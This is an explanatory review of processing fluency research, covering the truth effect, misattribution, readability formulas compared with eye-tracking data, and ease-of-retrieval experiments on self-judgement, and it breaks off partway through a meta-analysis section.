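# Processing fluency: how ease of reading, perceiving and recalling biases judgement

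## What processing fluency is and how ease becomes a judgement

Processing fluency is the felt ease or difficulty of a mental operation, such as reading a word or recalling a name. Psychologists study it because people use the feeling as evidence. People tend to judge what they process easily as truer, more familiar, better or safer than what takes effort, often even when the source of the ease is irrelevant to the judgement. Researchers call this the ease-of-processing heuristic, and they call low fluency disfluency. William James wrote about feelings of mental effort and familiarity in 1890. Memory researchers began systematic experiments in the 1980s, and the idea then spread to judgements of truth, coherence and risk, as Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) describe in *Fluency shapes evaluations*.

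The sentence "Osorno is a city in Chile" is harder to read on white paper in pale yellow than in black. The colour has no bearing on whether the statement is true, but it seems to affect whether readers believe it. In Reber and Schwarz (1999), *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates accepted statements of this form more often when they appeared in blue or red than in green, yellow or light blue. Most researchers explain this as the result of a chain of small inferences, any of which can fail.

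### The feeling and its neighbours

Processing fluency is how easy processing feels, which is different from how fast it happens. People recognise a familiar face very quickly and usually feel nothing in particular, whereas a blurred picture or a badly worded recipe feels like work. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness*, treat speed at several stages of processing as the input to a single feeling of ease. On that view, reading time is indirect evidence of fluency.

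Familiarity is a conclusion, roughly "I have met this before", and ease is one of the things that lead people to it. Fluency also differs from comprehension. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, a study of how people detect misinformation, gives the example of a student who finds an exam easy but does badly. Processing fluency is also unrelated to eloquence and to the "verbal fluency" of clinical testing. The HED Task Catalog's *Verbal Fluency Task* entry describes a test in which people have a fixed time, typically a minute, to produce as many words as they can that begin with a given letter or belong to a given category.

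Winkielman and colleagues complicate the definition of fluency by allowing for "unfelt fluency", in which easy processing influences a judgement without any conscious sense of ease. Their evidence includes experiments in which people judged repeatedly seen faces to be happier than new ones. If they are right, some effects that researchers attribute to fluency don't involve a feeling of ease, so an account based on how people interpret that feeling cannot explain them.

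### Where ease comes from

Researchers name the kinds of fluency after the operation that goes smoothly. Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing the form of something, as with black letters on white. Conceptual fluency is ease of grasping its meaning. For example, people take in the word "arrow" more readily if they have just completed the sentence "An archer shoots a bow and ...". Retrieval fluency is ease of recall, and a neighbour's surname is usually easier to recall than a primary school classmate's. Linguistic fluency comes from the wording of a text. "The firm used old pipes" reads more easily than "the enterprise utilised antiquated conduits".

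Alter and Oppenheimer's 2009 review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* ("metacognitive" means concerned with one's own thinking), brought together findings from fields that had developed separately. They argued that ease has the same influence on judgement however it arises. In a 2008 review, *The Secret Life of Fluency*, Oppenheimer had argued that ease also affects judgement indirectly, by changing what people attend to and which strategy they use to reach an answer.

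Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) later provided a good test of the claim that all kinds of ease act alike. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, they varied two kinds at once. In the first of their two experiments, 264 online participants saw trivia statements in high or low contrast; some statements restated the content of earlier ones and others were new. The researchers used paraphrases because word-for-word repetition would have made the look of the sentence easier to process as well as its meaning. Some participants judged whether the statements were true, and others judged how attractive they looked. Repeated content had the larger effect on truth judgements, and visual contrast had the larger effect on attractiveness. If ease were a single signal, the stronger manipulation should have had the larger effect on both judgements. All kinds of ease may still bias judgement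 in the same direction, as Alter and Oppenheimer thought, but the size of each kind's effect depends on what people are judging.

### From ease to an answer

Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, break the process into experience, attribution and interpretation. With the outside cause added in front, the case of Osorno goes like this:

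1. Black ink makes the letters easier to identify.
2. The reader has a slight sense that the sentence went in smoothly.
3. The reader puts that smoothness down to the sentence, and not to a good lamp or a clear head.
4. A belief about what ease signifies turns it into an answer: easy, so true.

The second and third steps are part of the broader feelings-as-information theory, which Schwarz and Clore first developed to explain the influence of mood. People use their feelings, including moods and bodily sensations, as they would any other information. They rely on a feeling more when it seems relevant to the task, and less when they have better information and the time and motivation to use it. For example, a reader who grew up in Osorno can judge a statement about the city from what they know, without relying on how easy the ink is to read.

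In the fourth step, people apply what Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, calls a naive theory, an everyday belief about what makes mental work easy or hard. Most such beliefs are correct within limits. For example, familiar material is easier to process than new material. In Schwarz's account of truth judgements, people infer that a statement that is easy to process is probably familiar, that if it is familiar, other people have probably said it, and that what many people say is probably right.

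Psychologists disagree about where the link between ease and truth comes from. Schwarz attributes it to naive theories, which are beliefs that a person could in principle put into words. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think that people also learn the link from feedback, much as they learn to see depth, and may be unable to say what they have learned. In the first experiment of Unkelbach (2006), *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency*, participants studied names and then practised telling old names from new ones, with feedback after each answer. For some participants, the new names in the practice phase were the ones with high contrast, which made them easy to read. In the final test, where contrast was no longer related to the right answer, these participants tended to call the easy names new, the reverse of the usual pattern.

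In 2007, Unkelbach trained people on colour contrast and then tested them on repetition, with every statement in plain black. People who had learned that faint statements were true now judged repeated statements less true than new ones, which suggests they had learned something about ease itself and not just a rule about colour. But when Silva and colleagues varied contrast and repetition together in a 2016 test, participants applied the reversed rule only to contrast and still treated repetition as a sign of truth. What people learn about one source of ease can therefore carry over to another, though apparently not when the source they trained on also varies in the test.

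### One feeling, several questions

Schwarz asks the reader to imagine listing six outstanding new restaurants in Chicago. The first two or three come quickly and the rest take effort. The effort might mean that Chicago has few such restaurants, or that the person has a poor memory for restaurants, has little interest in them, or is distracted today. The feeling is the same in each case. Schwarz argues that the question someone happens to ask usually determines which explanation the person adopts. A question about frequency brings to mind the belief that plentiful things are easy to recall, so the effort suggests that Chicago has few outstanding new restaurants. If the question is about memory, the person may take the same effort as a sign of poor memory.

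Perception experiments show the same flexibility. People judged that a word stayed on the screen longer, or looked clearer, if they had already encountered it. Background noise seemed quieter when it accompanied sentences they had heard before. In both cases past exposure caused the ease, but people attributed it to the display or the room, depending on the question. In a 1987 study by Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt, participants chose between a grey shape they had seen before and a new one. They tended to pick the old shape whether they were asked which they liked better, which was brighter or which was darker. The brightness result needs caution, because Seamon, McKenna and Binder repeated the task in two experiments in 1998 and found the effect for liking but not for brightness or darkness. *Fluency as a Cue to Authenticity* (2026) proposes that people also infer from ease whether they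 are living in accordance with their "true self".

An experimenter can also change people's judgement by supplying a naive theory. In 2001, Winkielman and Schwarz asked people to recall either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. They then told some participants that unpleasant periods are difficult to remember, and others that pleasant periods are. Among people asked for twelve events, those told that unpleasant periods are difficult to remember rated their childhoods as less happy than those told that pleasant periods are.

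Once people have explained a feeling of ease or difficulty in one way, they should rely on it less when answering other questions. Someone who struggles to name six new restaurants in Chicago and decides that the city has few should be less likely to blame their memory. Schwarz therefore predicted that the order of questions would strongly affect the answers, though in 2004 there was little direct evidence for this. Oppenheimer's study of surnames is consistent with the idea. People normally assume that an easily processed name is common, but they judged surnames such as Nixon and Lennon to be less common than those of people who were not famous. They could attribute the ease to fame, and seem to have over-corrected for it.

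### Misattribution and discounting

Misattribution is mistaking a feeling caused by one thing for information about another. Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard produced it in 1990 by flashing a list of words and then testing recognition with words that varied in visual clarity. Participants were more likely to believe that the clearer words had been on the list. The effect disappeared when they knew that the experimenters were manipulating clarity. This is an example of discounting, in which people set a feeling aside once they notice that it has an irrelevant cause.

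People can also do the opposite of discounting and give ease more weight than usual. In a 1991 study, Schwarz and colleagues told some participants that background music was responsible for how easy or hard they found a memory task, and these participants stopped using the ease or difficulty to judge themselves. But people who found recall easy despite supposedly distracting music gave their ease more weight. Both adjustments are sensible, but they depend on what people believe about the cause, and that belief may be wrong.

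Researchers differ on how often people misattribute fluency outside the laboratory. Unkelbach and Greifeneder expect people to find the right cause in most situations, because whatever makes processing stand out tends to be noticeable itself. Schwarz (2013), in the handbook chapter *Metacognition*, is less optimistic and describes people as very sensitive to the feeling of fluency but insensitive to its source. The experiments show that misattribution happens, but not how common it is, because their designers chose causes that participants were unlikely to notice.

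### Easier than what?

Whittlesea and Williams argued in 1998 that people register ease when it departs from what they expect. For example, people don't notice how easily they recognise their family at breakfast, but they would notice a stranger at the table or a friend's face in a crowd of strangers. Absolute fluency is how easy something is to process in itself, while relative fluency is how easy it is compared with its surroundings or with an expectation. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) also draws this distinction. Whittlesea and Williams had people read words and non-words aloud and say which they had seen earlier. Non-words such as "phrawg", which look odd but sound like a real word, took longer to process than ordinary words, yet people more often mistook them for items they had already seen, which is the opposite of what absolute fluency predicts.

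Repetition has a similar effect. In a 2009 study, Dechêne and colleagues showed people statements and later asked them to rate how true they were. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones when both were mixed in one list. This advantage disappeared when one list held only repeated statements and another only new ones. The same happened when people rated how much they liked Kanji characters.

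One possible explanation is that people compare their ease with a standard. Another, which Schwarz suggested in 2013, is that they simply respond more to any change in a feeling than to a steady state. He knew of no study that separated the two. Hansen and Wänke may have come closest in 2008, with experiments that exposed people to words related to ease or difficulty, to set up an expectation, before asking them for arguments. Actual ease influenced attitudes only when it clashed with the expectation. This result is hard to describe as a change in the experience of the task, so it slightly favours the first explanation.

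Under either interpretation, experiments will tend to find larger effects when each person sees both easy and hard items than when each person sees only one kind. Someone reading a whole document in one typeface is closer to the second situation.

### When an effect counts as a bias

Unkelbach and Greifeneder borrow a model from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judge something they cannot observe by combining cues they can. For a reader with a little knowledge of Chile, a simple version is

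J = aK + bF

where J is how true the statement seems, K is the support from what the reader knows, F is felt ease, and a and b are the weights the reader gives them. If black ink raises F by some amount ΔF, J rises by b × ΔF. Osorno has not moved. A fluency effect is a bias in this sense whenever the judgement moves with a feature unrelated to the correct answer. The reader may still be right, since black ink makes people readier to accept true statements as well as false ones. The fault lies in the dependence on ink.

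Unkelbach and Greifeneder define bias differently, as a mismatch between the weight people give to ease and its validity, meaning how well ease indicates truth in the environment where they use it. By that standard, someone could give ease exactly the weight that experience warrants and still be misled by the ink in a particular case. So whether relying on ease serves people well overall is a separate question from whether an irrelevant feature can shift their answers.

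### Four terms for reading the experiments

An effect size (d or g) is the difference between the average scores in two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.2, a randomly chosen score from the condition with the higher average is higher than one from the other condition about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

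A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible, for instance with the same city statements in the same colours. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method, as McGlone and Tofighbakhsh did when they used rhyme instead of colour to make sayings easier to process.

Mediation means that a cause works through an intermediate step. Here, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and that ease makes it seem truer. Showing that repetition raises belief does not establish that ease is the reason. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes a rival explanation from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain and must make a further effort to reject it. On that account, repeated statements could seem truer even if nobody felt any ease.

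## Measuring ease: word length, readability formulas and reading times

To show that ease links repetition to belief, researchers have to measure a feeling they can't observe directly. They can look at features of the material, such as word length, or record behaviour, such as reading times and eye movements. They can also ask people how hard the material was.

These methods measure different stages in the process that leads from text to judgement. Features of a text are only possible causes of ease, and their effect depends on the reader. A sentence about torts is easier for a lawyer than for a ten-year-old, although its syllable count is the same for both. Reading time reflects the processing itself, along with anything else that slows a reader down, including interest. Ratings come closest to the feeling of ease, but people give them afterwards and may base them on something else, such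 as how advanced the topic seems. If ease can influence judgement without being felt, as Winkielman and colleagues propose, ratings will also miss some of the ease that affects judgement.

### Readability formulas

A readability formula is an equation that scores the difficulty of a text from countable features. One of the earliest dates from 1928, when Vogel and Washburne studied 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked. They related the language of each book to the reading-test scores of the children who liked it. Anderson and Davison (1986) report in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* that the formula's predictions correlated 0.85 with the children's average scores.

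Rudolf Flesch, who wrote guides to plain English, published the Flesch Reading Ease formula in 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch describes 0 as "practically unreadable" and 100 as extremely easy, and sets 60 as the minimum for plain English. Comics averaged 92 in his samples, *Reader's Digest* 65, *Time* 52 and the *Wall Street Journal* 43.

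The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the same two counts but gives an American school grade, so higher scores mean harder text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The numbers in this equation come from a study of sailors. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 trainees at US Navy schools a standard reading test to determine each trainee's grade level. Each trainee also took a cloze test, filling in blanks where the researchers had removed every fifth word, on nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals. The researchers then assigned each passage the grade level at which half the readers filled at least 35 per cent of the blanks correctly. Earlier research had found that 35 to 40 per cent on a cloze test corresponds to about 75 per cent on multiple-choice questions. The passages ranged from grade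 5.5 to grade 16.3. The researchers used regression to find the weights, 0.39 and 11.8, that brought predicted grades as close as possible to the measured ones. These weights are based on Navy trainees reading Navy manuals in 1974, and Kincaid and colleagues offered them specifically for Navy use.

Part of their motive was that existing formulas disagreed. A passage about rope construction scored at grade 16 or above on two older formulas and at grades 10 to 12 on Flesch's. The three formulas became nearly interchangeable once the researchers fitted them to data from the same trainees.

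Two other common formulas keep sentence length but measure words differently. Dale-Chall, also from 1948, uses the percentage of words that are missing from a list of familiar ones. According to the website Readability Formulas, the list holds 3,000 words that American fourth graders, who are nine or ten years old, could understand. The Gunning Fog index of 1952 uses the percentage of words with three or more syllables:

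Fog grade = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of long words)

Flesch and Dale-Chall both drew on the McCall-Crabbs lessons, a set of reading exercises for schools. A text's Flesch score depends on the grade at which half the pupils got 75 per cent of the questions right, whereas Dale-Chall used a mark of 50 per cent.

All these researchers fitted their formulas to comprehension, even though Flesch's has "ease" in its name. Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a passage, and with how much interest, would be far better than children's test answers, but that nobody had such data. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* as a reason for their study, which tested the formulas against a large record of adults reading.

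### The two halves of a title

In 2006 Oppenheimer published a paper on needlessly long words under the title "Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity: Problems with Using Long Words Needlessly". The two halves say roughly the same thing. Treating each as a sentence gives these scores:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 6 |
| Syllables | 24 | 10 |
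| Syllables per word | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −55 | 60 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 23 | 6 |
| Gunning Fog grade | 33 | 9 |

The first half's Flesch score is 206.835 − (1.015 × 8) − (84.6 × 3), or −55.1, well below the bottom of Flesch's scale. The second half's is 206.835 − (1.015 × 6) − (84.6 × 1.67), or about 59.7, just under his minimum for plain English.

Sentence length accounts for about two points of the 115-point gap, and syllable count accounts for the rest. One extra syllable in every ten words lowers the Flesch score by 8.5 points, about as much as making every sentence eight words longer.

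The example exaggerates, because these formulas are meant for longer samples. A University of North Carolina guide describes taking Flesch's counts from three 100-word passages. Removing one syllable from a passage of that length raises the score by less than a point, but removing one from a six-word title raises it by 14. Replacing "Problems" with "Woes" would lift the second half from 60 to 74, although "woes" is the rarer word and the title would be no easier to read.

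### What the counts leave out

The Flesch formulas ignore word order, so scrambling a text doesn't change its score if the average sentence length stays the same. "Needlessly words long using with problems" also scores 60. The formulas also treat every short word as easy. "He sued in tort" and "He sued in court" both score 118, though many readers will stumble only on the first. Dale-Chall should do better here, because it counts words that nine-year-olds are unlikely to know, such as "tort".

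Anderson and Davison's main objection is that the features a formula counts correlate with difficulty but do not necessarily cause it. Texts on difficult subjects tend to use long words and long sentences, so counting these can identify difficult texts. But shortening the words and splitting the sentences may not make a text easier. When researchers tested such revisions, comprehension generally improved very little.

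Editing to the formula can even remove useful words. "She stayed home because she was ill" scores 103. Splitting it into "She stayed home. She was ill." raises the score to 119 but deletes "because", which connects the two facts. Nahatame's *Predicting Processing Effort During L1 and L2 Reading* cites experiments in which students generally understood a text better after researchers added connecting words and replaced ambiguous pronouns with nouns.

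Anderson and Davison also argue that the formulas fit less well than they appear to. In a 1966 study by Bormuth, features of the text explained 80 to 85 per cent of the variation in students' results, but Bormuth had used texts of widely varying difficulty and averaged the results by grade. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated the study in 1975 with seventh graders and texts suitable for them, the figure fell to between 20 and 40 per cent. It's easier to tell a first-grade primer from a physics textbook than to rank two books that a seventh-grade teacher might choose between. Anderson and Davison guessed that the best formulas might explain 10 per cent of the variation for individual readers.

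Fluency experiments usually compare two versions of one text, as Oppenheimer did when he replaced words in essays with longer synonyms. The versions differ little in difficulty, so a difference in their scores on readability formulas is weak evidence that readers felt one was easier to read.

### Long words and rare words

Common words tend to be short, so word length is a convenient stand-in for word frequency, but there are enough exceptions to matter. In a collection of about five million words of school reading, "people" appeared 7,989 times and "unladylike" twice. Yet a child who knows "lady" and "like" can easily work out "unladylike", whereas shorter words such as "tort" and "buffoon" have no familiar parts to help a child who has never met them.

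According to Anderson and Davison, readers can understand most long, rare words, such as "unladylike", from their parts. They cite an estimate that printed school English contains about 240,000 different words, of which 139,000 are compounds or derivatives that can be understood this way. Some indirect evidence suggests that children do use a word's parts to read it. In a 1983 study, Anderson and Freebody asked fifth graders to tick the real words in a list. The best quarter of readers ticked only 6.4 per cent of the invented words on average, but 70 per cent of these readers ticked "loyalment", which combines a real word with a real ending. Anderson and Davison tentatively concluded that long, rare words cause little difficulty for most children by the age of about 11. They made an exception for weak readers, who have trouble breaking a word into parts.

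Measuring word length instead of familiarity can reverse a result. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares biomedical texts simplified by people with versions by two language models, Mistral and QWen. On Flesch-Kincaid, which counts syllables, the models' texts scored as easier, at grades 11.8 and 11.5 against 12.7 for the human texts. On Dale-Chall, which uses a list of familiar words, the human texts scored as easier, at grade 9.4 against 12.3 and 12.4. The models apparently used shorter but less familiar words.

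Eye movements suggest that word length and frequency both matter, though at different moments. Nahatame and Uchida (2025), in *Relative importance of lexical features in word processing during L2 English reading*, used machine learning to predict how second-language readers of English looked at individual words. Length was the most important feature for several measures, while frequency or predictability mattered more for others. According to a University of Tsukuba summary, length was decisive for whether readers skipped a word.

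Part of the effect of word length on reading time is probably mechanical, since a long word takes up more space and may need a second look. "Grandmother" could easily take longer to read than "tort" and still feel easier. So a feature that predicts reading time well may predict the feeling of ease less well.

### Formulas against eye movements

Readers' eyes move along a line in jumps, pausing on some words, skipping others and sometimes going back. Longer pauses, fewer skips and more backward jumps are signs of harder processing. Eye tracking records all three, which makes it the most detailed behavioural measure of reading ease.

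Gruteke Klein and colleagues used it to test 20 ways of scoring readability. Their texts were 30 newspaper articles, divided into 162 paragraphs, which language teachers had rewritten in simpler English. The readers were 638 adults: 360 native speakers and 278 people with one of ten other first languages. Each read some paragraphs in the original and others in the simplified version. Simplification sped up reading by an average of 12 milliseconds a word for native speakers and 32 for the others.

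The researchers then asked whether a change in a paragraph's score predicted the change in how people read it. For each scoring method they calculated

r = correlation between (score of original − score of simplified version) and (reading measure for original − reading measure for simplified version)

If the method measures ease, readers should speed up most on the paragraphs whose scores improved most. Both versions of a paragraph have nearly the same content, so topic alone can't produce this correlation.

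Most of the correlations were low, and many were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This was true of the traditional formulas and of two commercial systems, Lexile and TextEvaluator, which did especially badly. It was also true of six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, when the researchers asked them to assign a school grade. Asking for a score from 1 to 100 instead made little difference.

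Simple properties of words generally did as well or better. Average word length and word frequency both predicted the changes in reading. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the preceding words)

If a language model gives "spoon" a probability of one half after "She stirred her tea with a", "spoon" has a surprisal of 1 bit. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024, such as "trowel", would have a surprisal of 10 bits. Scrambling the sentence would normally raise its average surprisal but wouldn't change its Flesch score. The main analysis took its probabilities from Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and they predicted reading better than the grades that much larger models gave when prompted.

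Word length probably predicted reading better than formulas that include it partly because the formulas mix it with sentence length. Other measures of sentence complexity, such as the distance between grammatically related words, also mostly failed to predict reading in this study. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, a formula that counts letters, were the strongest of the traditional formulas, and their scores track word length closely.

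In *Revisiting Text Readability and Processing Effort in Second Language Reading*, Nahatame and Yamaguchi analysed the eye movements of 41 Japanese-speaking students as they read English passages of more than 200 words, taken from three levels of a Japanese English exam. They tried to predict reading time, skips and backward jumps for each passage. According to the University of Tsukuba's summary, *English Text Readability Can Be Estimated Using Basic Linguistic Features*, sophisticated features of vocabulary, grammar and cohesion helped, but not much more than readability formulas or plain word and sentence length did. This seems to conflict with Nahatame's earlier study, which favoured the complex features for both native and second-language readers. In the newer paper, Nahatame and Yamaguchi raise the concern that previous work of this kind relied on short texts.

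The difference between the 41 students and the 638 adults doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Second-language readers may depend more on recognising individual words, which would favour simple counts, but Gruteke Klein and colleagues found much the same pattern in native and second-language readers, and 20 of their participants were Japanese speakers. The choice of eye-movement measure doesn't seem to explain it either, since their results largely held for eight further measures and for reading speed.

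A better explanation is that the teams compared different things. The Tsukuba passages differed in topic and exam level as well as in wording, and harder exams probably combine longer words with less familiar subjects. If so, a formula can predict reading time in part because its scores partly reflect the subject. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues ignored the pairing in their own data and correlated scores with reading across all the texts, most scoring methods did better, especially the traditional formulas. Anderson and Davison had noticed the same pattern in comprehension scores.

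Word length did well in both studies, so they also conflict less than their headline results suggest. Simple counts may be good enough for choosing among different passages for a class. For checking whether a rewrite made a text easier, the evidence favours surprisal or word length over the formulas, though that evidence comes only from adults reading English news. Simple formulas still dominate applied work, according to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026).

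### When a fast response isn't an easy one

Many fluency experiments record only how long people take to respond. This is cheap, and short times usually do go with easy material. But the time someone takes to judge an item includes more than the time needed to process it:

response time = time to process the item + time to decide on an answer

Something hard to process can still be easy to decide about. Bahník (2019), in *Disfluent, But Fast*, showed people invented words that varied in how easy they were to pronounce and asked how much they liked them. People preferred words that were easier to pronounce and words they had seen earlier in the experiment, as fluency research predicts. But they responded faster to both the very easy and the very hard words than to those in between.

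Extreme difficulty was plausibly a strong cue in itself. People may know at once that they dislike an unpronounceable string of letters, but take longer to decide about a moderately difficult word. A researcher who took fast responses as evidence of fluency would have grouped the hardest words with the easiest.

Timing people while they read, before they have to answer anything, avoids this problem, but people may still linger because a text interests them or rush because it bores them. First-pass reading time and rereading time can also change in opposite directions. In a 2021 study by Rets and Rogaten, second-language readers spent longer on simplified sentences than on the originals during the first pass, but less time rereading them. A researcher who measured only the first pass would have concluded that simplifying the texts had made them harder.

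Easy reading also does not guarantee understanding. Nahatame cites two studies in which the time people spent on particular sentences was unrelated to how accurately they answered questions about them. This is a problem for anyone who uses reading time to measure comprehension, but for fluency research it tends to support the distinction between ease and understanding.

### Asking readers

The most direct method is to ask people how easy something was to read. Their answers are somewhat related to how they read. Rayner and colleagues found in 2006 that readers paused more often and for longer on texts they rated as more difficult.

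People asked how difficult a text is consider more than its wording. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, examined the reasons people gave for judging explanations to be at elementary, high-school or graduate level. In 72 of 90 cases the reasons included vocabulary, and in 28 they included the stage at which the topic is taught, which doesn't depend on how clearly the explanation is written. A question about school level invites people to consider when a topic is taught, and "How easy was this to read?" should do so less.

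The wording of the question matters because the measures that best match human ratings are not the ones that best predict eye movements. Belem and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings on five sets of texts. Language models acting as judges matched the ratings best, far better than the traditional formulas. The model they used, Llama 3.3 70B, was among those that predicted eye movements poorly. The most likely reason is that language models' scores, like human ratings, reflect a text's topic and depth, which hardly changed between the two versions in the eye-tracking study.

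Ratings have a further drawback in experiments on judgement. Asking people how readable the print is may draw their attention to it, and people who notice an irrelevant source of ease tend to discount it. Researchers can avoid this by having one group rate how easy the sentences are to read and another judge whether they are true. They then know that the black sentences felt easier on average than the yellow ones, but they can't check whether the readers who felt more ease also believed more of the sentences.

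## Ease of recall and judgements of frequency and of oneself

Researchers can make a sentence harder to read without changing what it says. It's more difficult to change only how easily people recall examples, because whatever makes recall easier usually also leads people to recall more examples. This problem goes back to the start of research on ease of recall. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb they called the availability heuristic. It often gives good answers because common things tend to be easier to recall, but other factors also affect ease of recall and can lead to predictable errors.

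In one experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and another of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. They wrongly said that the first list had more men and the second more women. In another experiment, people overestimated how many words begin with r and underestimated how many have r as their third letter. A group of laboratories replicated the letter result in 2016 with about 2,900 participants and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5), according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

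Neither experiment shows that people used a feeling of ease. Participants also recalled about 50 per cent more of the famous names than of the others. They may have felt that famous men came to mind easily, or they may have gone through the names they remembered and noticed that most were men. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that the second possibility would make the heuristic rather trivial, because judgements always depend on what comes to mind. The 2016 result is just as ambiguous, because a larger sample doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

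### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, designed a task in which recalling more examples of a behaviour gave people more evidence of the trait but was also harder. In the first of three experiments, 40 female students at a German university described either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or six or twelve when they had behaved unassertively. They thought they were helping to write role-plays for relaxation training. In pretests, most students had produced eight or nine examples easily but struggled to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety, which the researchers averaged into one score.

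Someone who has just listed twelve assertive acts should feel more assertive than someone who has listed six if people judge themselves by what they recall, but less assertive if they judge by ease, because twelve acts are harder to recall. The table gives the average self-ratings from all three experiments, with higher numbers meaning more assertive. The first experiment used ten-point scales and the other two nine-point scales.

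| | Six assertive | Twelve assertive | Six unassertive | Twelve unassertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Experiment 3, music could not explain the ease or difficulty | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Experiment 3, music could explain it | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first two experiments, students who had listed twelve assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who had listed six. They even rated themselves as less assertive than students who had listed twelve unassertive acts. The result of the first experiment, which had nine or ten people in each group, fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The result of the second, which had 158 students, met it.

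The third experiment tested whether people would discount the ease or difficulty of recall if they could attribute it to music. Seventy-eight women listened to meditation music through headphones as they wrote. The researchers told some that the music helped people recall assertive moments, and others that it helped people recall insecure ones. A woman who easily listed six assertive acts could attribute the ease to music that supposedly brought back assertive moments, and one who struggled to list twelve could attribute the difficulty to music that supposedly brought back insecure ones. In these groups the pattern reversed, and women who had listed twelve assertive acts rated themselves as more assertive than those who had listed six. Menon and Raghubir (2003) also reversed the effect of ease by getting people to discount it, but found that the timing mattered.

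The music experiment is the best evidence of the three that people were relying on ease of recall, but participants found twelve examples only slightly harder to recall than six (6.7 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale). The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were again very small.

### Other ways to get the same result

Weaker later examples do not seem to explain why longer lists had less influence on the people who wrote them. Schwarz and colleagues had two judges rate the last two examples from 40 participants in the second experiment, and the longer lists did not end with weaker ones. In 1996, Wänke, Bless and Biller gave some people's lists to other people to read. Schwarz reports that short lists had more influence on the people who wrote them, while long lists had more influence on the people who only read them. If the extra examples had weakened the case,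 the long lists should have had less influence on readers too.

People might also draw conclusions from the number of examples requested. If they are asked for twelve, they may assume that most people can think of twelve, and those who struggle may decide that they are less assertive than most. Schwarz and colleagues considered this unlikely, because telling participants in the second experiment that others had found the task easy or hard made no significant difference. But with 13 to 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The effect was clearer among people whose own experience differed from what they had heard about others. This would be expected if people were comparing themselves with a norm, but Schwarz and colleagues had also predicted it from their own theory, so the manipulation could not have separated the two explanations.

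Tormala and colleagues (2007), in *Ease of retrieval effects in social judgement*, suggest that people struggling to think of one kind of example start to think of the opposite kind. A student trying to recall a twelfth assertive act may remember several times she gave in. She would then rate herself as less assertive because of those memories, and the feeling of difficulty might have no influence of its own.

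A cleaner test is to ask everyone for the same number of examples and vary only how easy recall feels. In 1993 Stepper and Strack asked participants for six examples each, but had some hold a light smile and others furrow their brows, an expression associated with effort. After recalling assertive acts, those who smiled rated themselves as more assertive than those who frowned, and after recalling unassertive acts, they rated themselves as less assertive. The number of examples requested can't explain these differences. However, large replications have since cast doubt on whether posed expressions affect feelings as the experiment requires. A better version would vary ease by some other means, use far more people, and record what else came to mind while participants were writing. If Tormala and colleagues are right, the effect should disappear among people who had equally many contrary memories.

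### The average of 263 studies

Researchers later used the few-or-many method to study many kinds of judgement. Dutch students thought they cycled more often after recalling three bicycle trips than after recalling eight. British students liked Tony Blair more after listing a few favourable thoughts about him than after listing many.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 published and unpublished studies of this kind, gathered by April 2014. They separated judgements of the thing people had just recalled, such as their own assertiveness, from more remote ones, such as how far away New York feels after listing good or bad things about it. For the direct judgements, the average correlation between list length and judgement was 0.25 in the predicted direction (d of about 0.5).

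That average is too high if researchers and journals tend to publish only significant results. A small study can reach significance only with a large effect, so in a selectively published literature the small studies will show the largest effects. Weingarten and Hutchinson used this pattern to estimate the bias, by fitting a line through the results:

observed effect = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error of the study)

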